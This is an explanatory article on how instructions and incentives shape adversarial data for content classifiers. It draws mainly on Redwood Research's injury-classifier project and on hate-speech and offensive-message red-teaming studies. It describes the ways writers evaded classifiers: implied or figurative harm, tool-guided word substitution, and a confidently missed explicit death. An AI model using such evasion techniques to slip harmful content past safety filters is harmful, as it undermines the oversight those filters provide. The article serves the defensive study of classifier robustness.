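# Collecting adversarial examples for content classifiers: how instructions and pay decide whether they are borderline or egregious

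## Content classifiers, adversarial examples and two meanings of "borderline"

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for violations of a stated rule, such as a ban on threats, so that a website or an AI company can block text that scores too high. Developers train it on texts that people have labeled as violations or as permitted. Some violations still get through, and one way to find them is to pay people to write new ones that the classifier misses. A text written or edited so that the classifier gets it wrong is called an adversarial example, and developers add such texts to the training data. A developer's instructions, and what it pays for, can decide whether writers submit ambiguous remarks that barely break the rule or clear, severe violations. This affects which failures retraining can remove.

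Classifiers of this kind now screen requests to some of the most capable chatbots. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added separate AI systems that detect requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology and hand them to a less capable model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The later Claude Opus 5 hands over cybersecurity requests less often, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A probe reads Opus 5's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which judges it.

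### From text to score to decision

OpenAI's moderation service is a typical classifier. A software developer sends it a text, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment or violence. OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the text contains content of that category. The developer then decides how to respond, and may filter the text, send it to a human reviewer or take action against the account it came from. Automatic blocking needs a threshold, a score above which a text counts as a violation.

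The classifier makes two kinds of error wherever the threshold lies. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of true violations that the classifier passes. The over-blocking rate, or false positive rate, is the share of permitted text that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases over-blocking.

In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, worked through an example that shows how differently the two errors turn up in practice. A firm wants to keep advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech. Such pages make up less than 0.1% of the web, and the firm's classifier is right about 95% of the pages of each kind. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its totals only work if 95% is the accuracy.) Taking 0.1% as the exact share gives these counts for a random sample of 20,000 pages:

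| | Classifier blocks | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Permitted pages | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

The miss rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, and the over-blocking rate is 999 in 19,980, also 5%. Although the two rates are equal, only 19 of the 1,018 pages that the classifier blocks are hateful.

How much over-blocking a developer can tolerate depends on the product. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set a very low threshold, about 0.002, for a classifier that detects injuries in fiction. The classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 violations in a random test set, but it blocked about a quarter of the permitted text. This was acceptable because a story generator can try another sentence, but a person whose question is blocked has less patience. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down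 public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off Fable 5's filter in its first days, though Anthropic's model soon answered it normally.

Some published figures measure neither rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its classifier refused 0.05% of all queries, harmful and harmless together, during a month's trial on real traffic to one of Anthropic's models. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the over-blocking rate cannot have been much above 0.05%, but we can't infer anything about the miss rate from this figure.

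### Why developers go looking for failures

The table of counts also shows why reading random samples is a poor way to find misses. Someone at the advertising firm would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and would come across about 1,000 false alarms along the way. Specific kinds of harm are rarer still. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) used a set of 97,320 forum comments, of which annotators had marked 7,671 as toxic and only 224 as threats. A classifier that missed 5% of threats would miss about 11 in the whole set, or one in every 8,700 comments. A firm that filters billions of pages will still meet such errors constantly.

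Active learning reduces the work of labeling by having people label only the texts on which the model is unsure. Attenberg and colleagues objected that this finds errors only among known unknowns, the cases where the model's score is uncertain, and misses unknown unknowns, where the model is confident and wrong.

Confident errors usually come from gaps in the training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the model can learn to rely on it and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, even though any person can see that it is a dog. The error is systematic, since it affects white dogs in general. Lakkaraju and colleagues base their search method on the assumption that such errors cluster together.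 If they do, finding one helps to find others.

People can find such errors by deliberately looking for them. Attenberg and colleagues asked online workers to submit web pages that their classifiers would get wrong, and paid more for errors the classifiers made with more confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly across the range of scores, which already turns up more errors than ordinary random sampling. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were hateful or adult pages that the model had rated benign with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the random sample had scores near the cut-off. Because the workers were looking for errors, these percentages measure how efficient the search was and can't be used to estimate how often such pages occur on the web.

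### Attack, label, retrain

A single hunt leaves the developer with a list of failures. To get a better classifier, the developer has to train on that list and then look again, because the retrained model will have failures of its own. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, set this out as a loop for a classifier of offensive messages:

1. Build a classifier from existing data, in their case comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.
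2. Ask people to break it by submitting messages that they consider offensive and that the classifier marks as safe.
3. Fix it by training a new model on the old data plus the new messages.
4. Repeat with the new model as the target.

The people who write the messages are called writers. Before retraining, many projects also have labellers, who are people other than the writer, decide whether each text really breaks the rule. A round is one pass through attacking a fixed classifier, labelling the results and retraining.

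Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Writers saw the classifier's result immediately and had two tries to earn each point in a game that paid no money. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. Writers reached 1,000 messages in every round, so each retrained model still made mistakes, but the writers' average scores fell over the rounds.

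Dinan and colleagues found that retraining helped. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses offensive messages or flags safe ones. On test messages from all three rounds, the final model scored 67.6. A model they trained on the same number of offensive messages, written with no classifier to beat, scored 41.8. But the score on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0.

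### Two scales that share a word

People who work on classifiers use "borderline" in two senses, which causes much confusion about adversarial data. In the first sense, a text is borderline if it is so close to the edge of the rule that careful human readers may disagree on the label. An egregious violation, at the far end of the same scale, is both severe and unmistakable to a human reader. A single rude word to a stranger may unmistakably break a rule without being severe enough to be egregious. Instructions to writers may therefore set a severity floor, the least serious content that a writer may submit as a violation. Safe near misses are texts that resemble violations but fall just on the permitted side of the rule, such as "that joke killed me" on a forum that bans threats.

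The other scale is the model's score. A text is near-threshold if its score is close to the cut-off, whatever people think of it. A violation with a score far below the cut-off is a confident miss.

Suppose a forum bans insults and threats against other members and blocks any post that scores above 0.50. The posts and scores below are invented:

| | Near-threshold (score 0.47) | Confidently missed (score 0.02) |
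|---|---|---|
| Borderline for people | "Did you write this all by yourself?" | "What a brave choice of topic." |
| Egregious for people | "Post that again and I'll come round and break your legs." | "Kindly stay in this evening, as I shall be calling to break your legs." |

The classifier lets all four posts through. Some readers would take the two in the upper row as sneers and others as friendly remarks, so whether the classifier has made a mistake on either one depends on whether the labellers call it a violation. Any reader would call the two in the lower row violations.

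The errors in the two columns need different fixes. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would block both posts on the left without any retraining, but it would also cause some extra over-blocking. To catch the posts on the right this way, the forum would have to block everything above 0.01, probably including a large part of its ordinary conversation, so fixing those errors requires new training data. The courteous threat is the worst of the four failures because it is severe and unambiguous, and no tolerable change of threshold would stop it.

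Near-threshold texts are the same as known unknowns only when the threshold is near the middle of the range of scores. With a threshold of 0.002, like the one Ziegler and colleagues chose, a text can be right at the threshold even though the model rates it as almost certainly safe.

Some of the founding work already mixed the two scales. Attenberg and colleagues use "severity" for the size of the model's error, so a page counts as a severe miss when the classifier was certain it was benign, no matter how mild or vile the page is. They needed only one scale because they assumed, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute a page's true label once they knew it, which rules out borderline cases. Without that assumption, their measure ranks "What a brave choice of topic" level with the courteous threat.

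Other sources keep probability and severity separate. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for the filters on its Gemini models, explains that they block text by the probability that it is unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. It gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, though a reader may well find the second worse. Google's cloud service also returns a severity score, and *Safety and content filters* notes that either score can be high while the other is low. In one sample result on that page, a text scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. Having both scores is useful for setting filters, but the severity score also comes from a model, and a model that has never seen politely worded threats may well underrate them. A developer who wants to know whether a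 data set is egregious therefore has to ask people.

Google Research ran a contest in 2020 and 2021 whose rules set conditions on both scales. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes how participants looked for photographs that people can interpret reliably and that many models confidently mislabel. An entry scored only if human raters confirmed it and their votes went against the average machine score. The condition on human judgement concerned only clarity, since a mislabelled photograph need not harm anyone.

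### Moving a writer along one scale

If the scales are separate, an instruction should be able to shift writers' messages on one without shifting them on the other. Dinan and colleagues came close to testing this. They asked some writers to submit offensive messages that beat the classifier and others simply to submit offensive messages, with otherwise identical instructions. The original classifier caught many of the messages from the plain request but none from the first adversarial round, because a message only counted in that round if the classifier missed it. The wording also differed. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, 13% of the ordinary messages and none of the adversarial ones contained profanity, while 11% of the ordinary messages and 19% of the adversarial ones contained figurative language. Yet Dinan and colleagues judged both sets to be "clearly offensive", so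 the instruction to beat the classifier had changed the scores without making the messages ambiguous.

This is decent evidence that a violation can be hard to detect without being borderline. The evidence is weaker on severity, which Dinan and colleagues did not rate, so the adversarial messages may have been somewhat milder than the others. The task also did not require the classifier to be confidently wrong, since any message it scored on the safe side of the cut-off counted.

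The forum could tell its writers to submit only threats of physical harm and not mention the score. That would make their posts more egregious, but the classifier would already catch many of them. An instruction that mentions only the score doesn't control how egregious the posts are, because a writer who has to get below 0.05 can succeed either by disguising a threat or by starting from a remark that was barely an insult.

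The instructions and pay a developer sets therefore affect the finished classifier. They influence which texts the writers submit, and the labellers then decide which of those texts break the rule. Training on the labelled texts moves the learned boundary, the line between what the new model blocks and what it passes. The remaining failures are the violations still on the wrong side of that line. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use adversarial data sets for language models, and argue that choices about which harms to include and how to measure success shape the safeguards that follow. Interviews can document those choices but cannot measure how much each one changes a trained classifier. On the invented forum, if the writers can meet their target with sneers, the courteous threat may never reach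 a labeller, and the next model may well score it 0.02 again.

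## What happened when contractors were told to lower an injury classifier's score

In 2021 and 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, hired contractors to get descriptions of injuries past a content classifier. Most of what they produced was indirect or ambiguous. The team later came to believe that its own instructions were to blame, which would be a mistake much like the forum's. Neither its paper nor its later retrospective reports a run with different instructions, so this diagnosis is an informed guess, and other explanations fit the facts.

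### The task and the rule

Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, described the aim in September 2021 in *Redwood Research's current project*. The developers of a very powerful AI might want it never to deceive them, for example, and might have a slow and costly way to check any single action. They would then need a fast classifier that catches everything the slow check would. Redwood wanted to practise on a harmless problem, so it used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophic behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training and a small model can learn the task fairly well.

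The system uses a language model to propose a fourth sentence after three sentences of fan fiction, and a classifier to score it. If the classifier blocks the sentence, the language model tries again, up to 100 times. The classifier was a language model with 304 million parameters, which Redwood first trained on 166,210 passages. Redwood chose the passages using rules of thumb that favoured injuries, such as looking for "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". Labellers still found injuries in only 10% of them.

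Under a written rule, the labellers had to answer yes if, on the most natural reading, the new sentence introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury already mentioned was worse than a reader would have expected. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and to be at least as severe as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted too. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes eight pages of guidance on edge cases. For example, injuries to vampires counted but injuries to skeletons did not.

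Under this rule, the new sentence can count as a violation without describing the injury, for example if it lets the reader work out that somebody died long ago. Careful readers might therefore disagree about many cases.

The team had more obvious failures in mind at the start. By 20 September 2021, when it had done little beyond ordinary training, Shlegeris had listed the worst misses he knew of, including one where a character charges with a knife that hits another character in the back and one where the narrator drops a baby while running. He planned to judge the classifier by how bad its worst misses were, and he invited readers to look for "more egregious failures". He did not count passages where the story generator also missed the injury, which he tested by having language models continue the story and checking whether anyone turned out to be hurt.

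### What the writers had to do

Redwood needed people because it had no automatic way to tell whether a passage contained an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that if some other model could tell, the team should have used it as the classifier. The team tried training a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed. But the passages were too similar, and often the classifiers disagreed only because one had wrongly flagged a harmless passage.

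The human writers used a web page that showed the classifier's score and accepted a passage once the score fell below 5%. In the later version of the page, the writers had to rewrite a violent passage so that its score dropped but it stayed violent. The instructions included the line "your label for it should still clearly be a Yes".

Ziegler, posting as dmz, later described the instruction differently. According to dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, the team told the writers to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious.

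The two wordings give writers different incentives. The web page set a fixed target for the score and asked for a clear violation, so a writer who had reached 4% could stop lowering the score and work on making the injury plainer. If the aim is the lowest possible score, 1% is better than 4%, and a writer can always make the injury a little less clear to lower the score further. The writers may well have received both messages.

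Neither wording asked for a severe injury. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the writers, says Redwood's requirements included a minimum severity, presumably the bruise or cut. That minimum gave writers no reason to describe anything worse. The page also showed them the classifier's score but no measure of severity, which they had to judge for themselves.

Ziegler and colleagues published a record of one attack that shows how trying to lower the score can lead a writer away from a clear violation. The opening passage described a search through more than a hundred bodies in a ruined building, and it scored 0.67. After 19 minutes of edits, the score was 0.0059. The writer then added a clause about someone who had survived "the attack", which made the violence clearer, and the score rose to 0.072. Two minutes later, the writer had changed the clause to one about smuggling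 people towards a border, and the score had fallen to 0.0034. This is only one session, which the researchers chose to demonstrate their tool, but a writer trying to lower the score will tend to cut whatever makes the injury obvious.

Surge AI looked for patient people with a background in creative writing and some understanding of machine learning. The writers' simplest tricks failed. Two that worked were implying the injury and describing it in figurative language, and the writers then tried variations on whatever had worked. Surge AI gave this account while promoting its services, but Ziegler also told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies. Since both tricks make an injury less explicit, a writer who reuses them will fill a data set with indirect cases while believing that each one breaks the rule.

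### Three sets of attacks

The team attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each one.

| Attack | How Redwood obtained the passages | Training examples | Share labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Writers composed them on the web page | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased | GPT-3, a language model, reworded existing examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Writers edited violent passages with software that suggested words | 4,904 | 62% |

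Writers were supposed to submit a manual example only if they believed it contained an injury, but labellers found injuries in fewer than half of these examples. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain the gap. Some writers may have been careless, but we would also expect a low share if many of the passages were borderline.

To make the paraphrases, the team asked GPT-3 to change names and details while keeping the events and any implied injury. The team kept only the versions that the classifier passed and had people label them. This produced more data for less human effort, but if the original only hinted at an injury, a faithful paraphrase would too.

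In the tool-assisted attack, writers started from a violent passage. The software highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a writer clicked on a word, the software listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. After each change, the writer had to decide whether the passage still described an injury.

The threshold during data collection was 5%, but the finished filter's was about 0.2%, so a passage that scored 3% counted as a success even though the finished filter would have blocked it. When the team measured its results, writers had to get below the real threshold, which the software displayed as 5% so that the task looked the same.

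### Attacks took twice as long

For the main measurement, writers used the tool to attack the original classifier and three later versions, each trained with another kind of attack added to the data. The work lasted 14 days. Each writer spent at least three days on each classifier without knowing which one it was. The team divided the recorded hours by the number of successful attacks, and at least two other contractors checked every success. A smaller experiment timed writers without the tool. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

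| | Original classifier | Classifier trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Training about doubled the time an attack took, with or without the tool. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had beaten earlier versions. Passages that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining fixed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. Redwood had wanted a filter that never fails, but a contractor with the tool could still beat the final classifier about twice an hour.

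The training made no visible difference on ordinary text. The original classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the random test set, and the later versions missed three, two and two. These counts are too small to rank the classifiers.

At this threshold, the four classifiers together missed only four different passages of random text. The researchers thought one was clearly an injury, because it mentioned a new character who had died, and the final classifier caught it. The final classifier missed two others, a remark that someone had not looked well and a hint that a person had died in a past life. The few misses were therefore mostly borderline, but this could not reassure the team about attacks, because an attacker does not choose passages at random.

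### Why the successful attacks became milder

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how egregious the successful attacks were. One researcher rated ten tool-assisted examples for each of the four classifiers, without knowing which classifier each example had beaten. The scale ran from 1, for no injury, to 10, for a specific injury of the greatest severity. The rating combined how severe the injury was with how likely it was that an injury had happened at all. On average, the examples that beat the more heavily trained classifiers were somewhat less egregious.

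The highest-rated example against the original classifier was a passage in which one character tells another that the hand he has hurt was his only one. Against the final classifier, it was a passage in which a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died.

The researchers took the decline as a sign that the classifier had learned to catch plain injuries and that only faint ones still got through. But the same decline would appear if the writers had changed their approach and the classifier had become no better at catching plain injuries. When a score is harder to lower, softening the injury is an easy way to lower it enough, and writers who do this will submit milder passages even if severe ones could still get through.

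The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations, because the writers chose both the injury and the disguise. Redwood could have tested them by asking for an unmistakable death every time and comparing how long writers took to get one past each classifier. The evidence is also thin, since one person rated only forty passages, all from attacks on the finished classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues give no such ratings for the 6,396 manual and tool-assisted examples used for training.

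A labelling mistake made it easier to get relatively borderline examples accepted. Labellers could normally answer "Unsure", but because of a miscommunication with the company that ran the work, they didn't have this option for the test data. They had to choose yes or no, and they answered yes for many of the borderline examples. This affected the attacks on all four classifiers, so it cannot explain the decline unless writers relied on such examples more as the classifier improved.

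The doubling of attack times is harder to interpret because the later attacks were also milder. The time needed to get an equally serious injury past the classifier may have more than doubled, but the writers may also never have looked hard for serious injuries.

### An unmistakable death

The retrospective gives a typical example of what the contractors found. A character has just slit an enemy's throat with some difficulty, and in the new sentence she says her companion had made it look easy the day before. A reader can infer that the companion also cut somebody's throat, but dmz calls this indirect and ambiguous.

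Nate Thomas, one of the researchers, used the same tool to look for something worse. After about 40 minutes he had a passage in which a man's eyes exploded and he "died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Ziegler and colleagues printed a close variant and said it took a researcher about an hour. Astral Codex Ten printed several more examples that Redwood had supplied, with explicit violence in the middle of unrelated material.

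These examples show that the final classifier could still miss an egregious violation with high confidence. They are also evidence against the idea that the contractors wrote mild examples because nothing else would work. Forty minutes is longer than their average of 26, but well within a working day. There is no comparable time for the original classifier, so the examples don't show whether training had made egregious attacks harder.

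They do not show that the instructions made the difference either. The researcher knew the project's purpose and was deliberately looking for an unambiguous death, and he may also have been a better attacker. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the gap partly to researchers' use of different methods and called for better training of human attackers. A few months later, dmz wrote "We can't blame the contractors" and put the emphasis on the instructions they had received rather than on their skill.

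### Redwood's explanations for falling short

dmz admitted that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. Nor did he think it had shown that adversarial training cannot work, because the team had made too many choices that might explain the result. He offered several explanations under the label "informed speculation".

dmz thought the worst failures survived partly because of the writers' incentives. The team had told the writers to minimise the classifier's score, so they pushed as close to the border of injury as they could. He thought Redwood would have had a better chance of eliminating the worst failures if it had rewarded the most egregious examples and improved the tool to help find them. He was not surprised that such failures survived, since the team had not trained on examples like them.

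This account fits the recorded session and the tricks that Surge AI described. But every writer was trying to get a low score, so there is no comparison group. The incentives beyond the instructions are also unclear. Ziegler and colleagues had no hourly pay figures because a third party handled the contracts. Astral Codex Ten mentions a bounty for passages that were clearly violent and scored low, but the paper does not report one. If it existed, the writers already had a reason to make the violence clear, which makes bad incentives alone a less convincing explanation.

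Another explanation was that the model was too small to learn from so few examples. dmz checked how the classifier scored tool-assisted examples that the team had kept out of training. With a threshold of 50%, it rated more than 99% of them as safe, although labellers had marked 79% of the training examples of this kind as injuries. (The paper gives 62% for that share, and neither source explains the difference.) At the 0.2% threshold that Redwood used, the classifier caught most of the held-out injuries. Training had apparently raised their scores above that threshold, but almost never to 50%. The team also repeated the adversarial examples several times in training, with almost no effect.

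Because the classifier was a small model, it is harder to know how much egregious examples would have helped. They might have improved even this model if a plainly described death is easier to learn from than a hint about a fight the day before. Or the model might have learned to recognise a few odd passages and still missed the next plainly described death in a new setting.

The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so writers could reuse a trick for a long time after finding it. dmz thought that retraining after each of many small batches might have defeated the familiar tricks and forced writers to try new ones. But frequent retraining would not necessarily make the new attacks more severe. If writers respond to a classifier that is harder to fool by softening the injury, retraining could speed up the drift towards borderline examples unless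 the instructions also changed.

Passages that a writer has edited word by word with the tool often read strangely, and the classifier may have learned to flag this style without getting better at recognising injuries. dmz suspected that this accounted for much of the apparent improvement. If he is right, the doubling of attack times overstates how much safer the classifier became, since an attacker who wrote in a different style would not face the same difficulty.

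The last explanation was the task itself, since a classifier could fail just by not understanding that a passage implied an injury. A larger model would make fewer such errors, but Redwood would learn little from that about its real concern, an AI that causes harm because it is capable. dmz suggested counting only injuries that the new sentence vividly describes and training the story generator to avoid them. In a related proposal, Ziegler told Filan he would have tested the classifier against a narrow rule and trained it on a wider one, so that ambiguous cases fell into a safety margin and did not count as catastrophes.

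The task and the incentives are overlapping explanations for the borderline examples. Writers can only rely on borderline examples if the rule covers many of them, and Redwood's rule did, because it counted implied and past injuries. If the rule had covered only vivid descriptions, the same instruction to minimise the score might have produced much more obvious examples. Redwood could have separated the two explanations by changing the rule for one group of writers and the incentive for another.

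### Readers' replies and the question left open

Quintin Pope, the first reader to take up the egregious example, tried it on GPT-3. GPT-3 got it wrong when he simply asked whether the passage contained violence or injury, but it became much more reliable when he had it go through the text sentence by sentence before answering. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the passage to beat Redwood's classifier. He argued that the important question was how easily someone with the tool could find a failure in whichever model they attacked. Pope answered that GPT-3 had failed until it reasoned step by step, and he agreed that attacking the step-by-step version directly would be interesting.

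Pope's result somewhat supports the view that the classifier's limited ability was part of the problem, but it covers only one passage, and nobody in the exchange reported an attack on the step-by-step version. It also doesn't resolve the question of incentives, since a stronger classifier would still need training data, and writers told to minimise its score could still drift towards borderline examples.

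Nathan Helm-Burger, another reader, thought that the retrospective might be unfair to what the team had accomplished, and that leaving a task unfinished did not mean failing at it. The commenter habryka called the project reasonable and praised the team for correcting its earlier overstatement.

Rubi Hudson asked why Redwood was stopping when it had so many ideas for improvement. dmz replied that the changes would basically mean starting from scratch, and that the team expected to learn faster from simpler problems.

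Redwood planned to continue with tasks that a computer can check. According to Astral Codex Ten, one candidate was deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced. dmz's questions for this work included whether developers need to train on the worst failures, and how far training on weaker attacks protects a model against stronger ones. A bracket task can test both without people writing or labeling examples, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the contractors would have written more obvious injuries if Redwood had asked for them.

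## Writing the rule and the instructions

Redwood gave all its contractors much the same goal, so its data can't show what a different instruction would have produced. Other teams have varied which rule the text must break, how serious the violation must be, what counts as success, which examples and topics the writers get, and whether the writers start from an existing text. The best evidence is on what counts as success. Evidence on severity is much thinner because most of these teams did not measure it.

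### The rule and the severity floor

Dinan and colleagues counted a message as offensive if it was unsuitable for a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. They kept the rule loose to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definition. A loose rule helps variety, because writers can submit slurs, sexual remarks or threats, but it also counts very mildly offensive messages.

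A later part of the study shows how low the bar for an offensive message was. Writers had to add an offensive reply to a conversation between two strangers. In one conversation, a stranger says they cook now and then but prefer to read, and the writer replies, "reading the menu doesnt count". Most people would call that a mild dig. Writers also found this task easier than the last round of single messages, and their average score rose from 1.6 points out of 5 to 2.89. Dinan and colleagues explain that the conversation often let writers suggest something offensive without saying it outright. Writers have little reason to work on a threat when a mild dig earns the same point.

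A developer can set a higher threshold for harm in the rule itself. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules. One rule covered access to goods, services and activities that do direct physical harm, "such as death, disability, or hospitalization". A bruise would probably not count under this rule, though it did under Redwood's.

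Raising the minimum severity removes mild examples, but it probably makes successful examples harder to produce, and the data will no longer cover lesser violations that the classifier still has to block. It also doesn't ensure that the harm is clear. One of Redwood's typical examples hinted that a character had once cut somebody's throat, which is severe but ambiguous. Instructions therefore need to specify both how serious the harm must be and how plainly the text must show it.

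The rule for crediting writers can also be stricter than the rule for training the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a cautious classifier, so during training they treated passages labelled "Unsure" as injuries. That is reasonable for training, but if writers also get credit for "Unsure" passages, they can meet their target with ambiguous text.

Dividing the rule into types makes drift in the data easier to notice. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained writers to attack a hate-speech classifier over four rounds. From the second round on, they recorded the type of each hateful entry, such as threatening language or animosity (which they define as implicit or subtle abuse).

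| Share of hateful entries | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Animosity | 15% | 24% | 29% |

Agreement among the people who checked the entries also fell, from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Vidgen and colleagues note that people tend to disagree more about animosity. Their measure also counted an entry as disputed if a checker found it unrealistic, so the fall doesn't only reflect disagreement about what counts as hate. They changed both the classifier and the instructions between rounds, so we can't tell which caused the drift. But the share of threats didn't stay steady even though every round's rule covered them. A developer who wants threats in the later rounds will probably have to ask for a set number of them.

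Defining the harm in more detail may make successful attacks rarer. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied instructions for red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its failures. They had a language model adapt the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, then use each version to write attacks on five chat models, including itself. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not.

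Some other difference among the five original instructions may explain this gap, since each either had a definition or lacked one. The researchers also pooled harms of different severity, so the result doesn't rule out that a definition makes successes fewer but more serious. And people attacking a content classifier may respond to a definition differently from a language model attacking a chatbot.

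### Asking writers to beat the classifier

Dinan and colleagues still provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison of goals. They collected 3,000 messages that only had to be offensive and 3,000 that also had to get past the classifier, with otherwise identical instructions. They found both sets clearly offensive.

The two sets differed in how the messages gave offence:

| | Plain request | Adversarial round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
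|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Contains the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

These figures come from automatic word counts. In the blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, people also found more negation (23% in the first adversarial round, against 12% for the plain request) and more figurative language. More of the adversarial messages required world knowledge, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

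The kinds of offence also changed. Bullying fell from 60% to 28% of messages, attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%, and violent messages rose from 10% to 15%. These changes don't suggest that the writers moved to milder offences, though the categories don't measure severity and, with samples this small, the rise in violence could be chance.

Besides having a different goal, writers in the adversarial group saw the classifier's result for each message and could try again, so they could learn what it caught. The classifier also filtered their messages, because no message it caught could enter the adversarial set. It caught 58% of the test messages from the plain request, so the adversarial set would have contained less profanity even if both groups had written in the same way. Dinan and colleagues do not report a comparison of the adversarial messages with only the plain messages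 that the classifier missed, which would have shown how much the writers changed their style.

They then trained one model on each set, together with the original Wikipedia comments, and tested both models on new messages of both kinds. They compared the models by F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of offensive messages that the model catches, or 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

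F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Each test contained 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones taken from small talk. A model that flagged everything would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, giving it an F1 of 18 out of 100.

The message counts below are worked back from the published percentages.

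| | Trained on plain messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offensive messages caught, out of 300 | 256 | 275 |
| Adversarial offensive messages caught, out of 300 | 86 | 195 |
| Safe messages flagged in each test, out of 2,700 | 26 | 82 |
| F1 on the plain test | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| F1 on the adversarial test | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The adversarially trained model caught more plain offensive messages than the other model. Its F1 was lower only because it also flagged more safe messages, about 3% of them compared with 1%.

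Part of the adversarially trained model's advantage on the adversarial test may also come from flagging messages more readily. Dinan and colleagues set each model's cut-off using messages of the kind it had trained on. Lowering the plain-message model's cut-off until it also flagged 3% of safe messages would have let it catch some more adversarial messages, but they do not report how many. It missed many of them at its original cut-off, catching 58 of the 100 test messages from the first adversarial round and only 8 of the 100 from the third.

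The goal of beating the classifier therefore made the data harder without making the messages ambiguous. But these writers only had to get the score below a fixed cut-off, while Redwood's writers, according to dmz, had to push it as low as possible.

### Sample examples

Most instructions include a few examples, and writers tend to copy them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 data sets, most of them collections of questions that paid workers wrote to test language models. For each data set, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples. On average, about 73% of the examples followed that pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions in the finished data. In one data set, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the workers' questions.

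Such a match could arise because the task itself calls for certain questions. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. In the task about how long an event lasts, 68% of questions took the form "how long" with examples and 38% without. In the other task, 32% followed the "What is the name" pattern with examples and 8% without. The sample is small, but the differences are large and in the expected direction.

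This kind of copying also affects what a model learns. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. For the smaller models in their main results, average F1 fell from 55.9 on questions with the pattern to 42.2 on questions without it. For the larger models, it fell less, from 54.5 to 50.

Nobody in this study wrote harmful text, and the patterns concerned wording, not severity. But writers probably also take the level of severity from the examples they see. If all the sample violations on the invented forum are sneers, a writer may reasonably conclude that they should write sneers too.

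Leaving examples out has a drawback too. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. As with definitions, the comparison uses only a handful of original texts, which differ in other ways.

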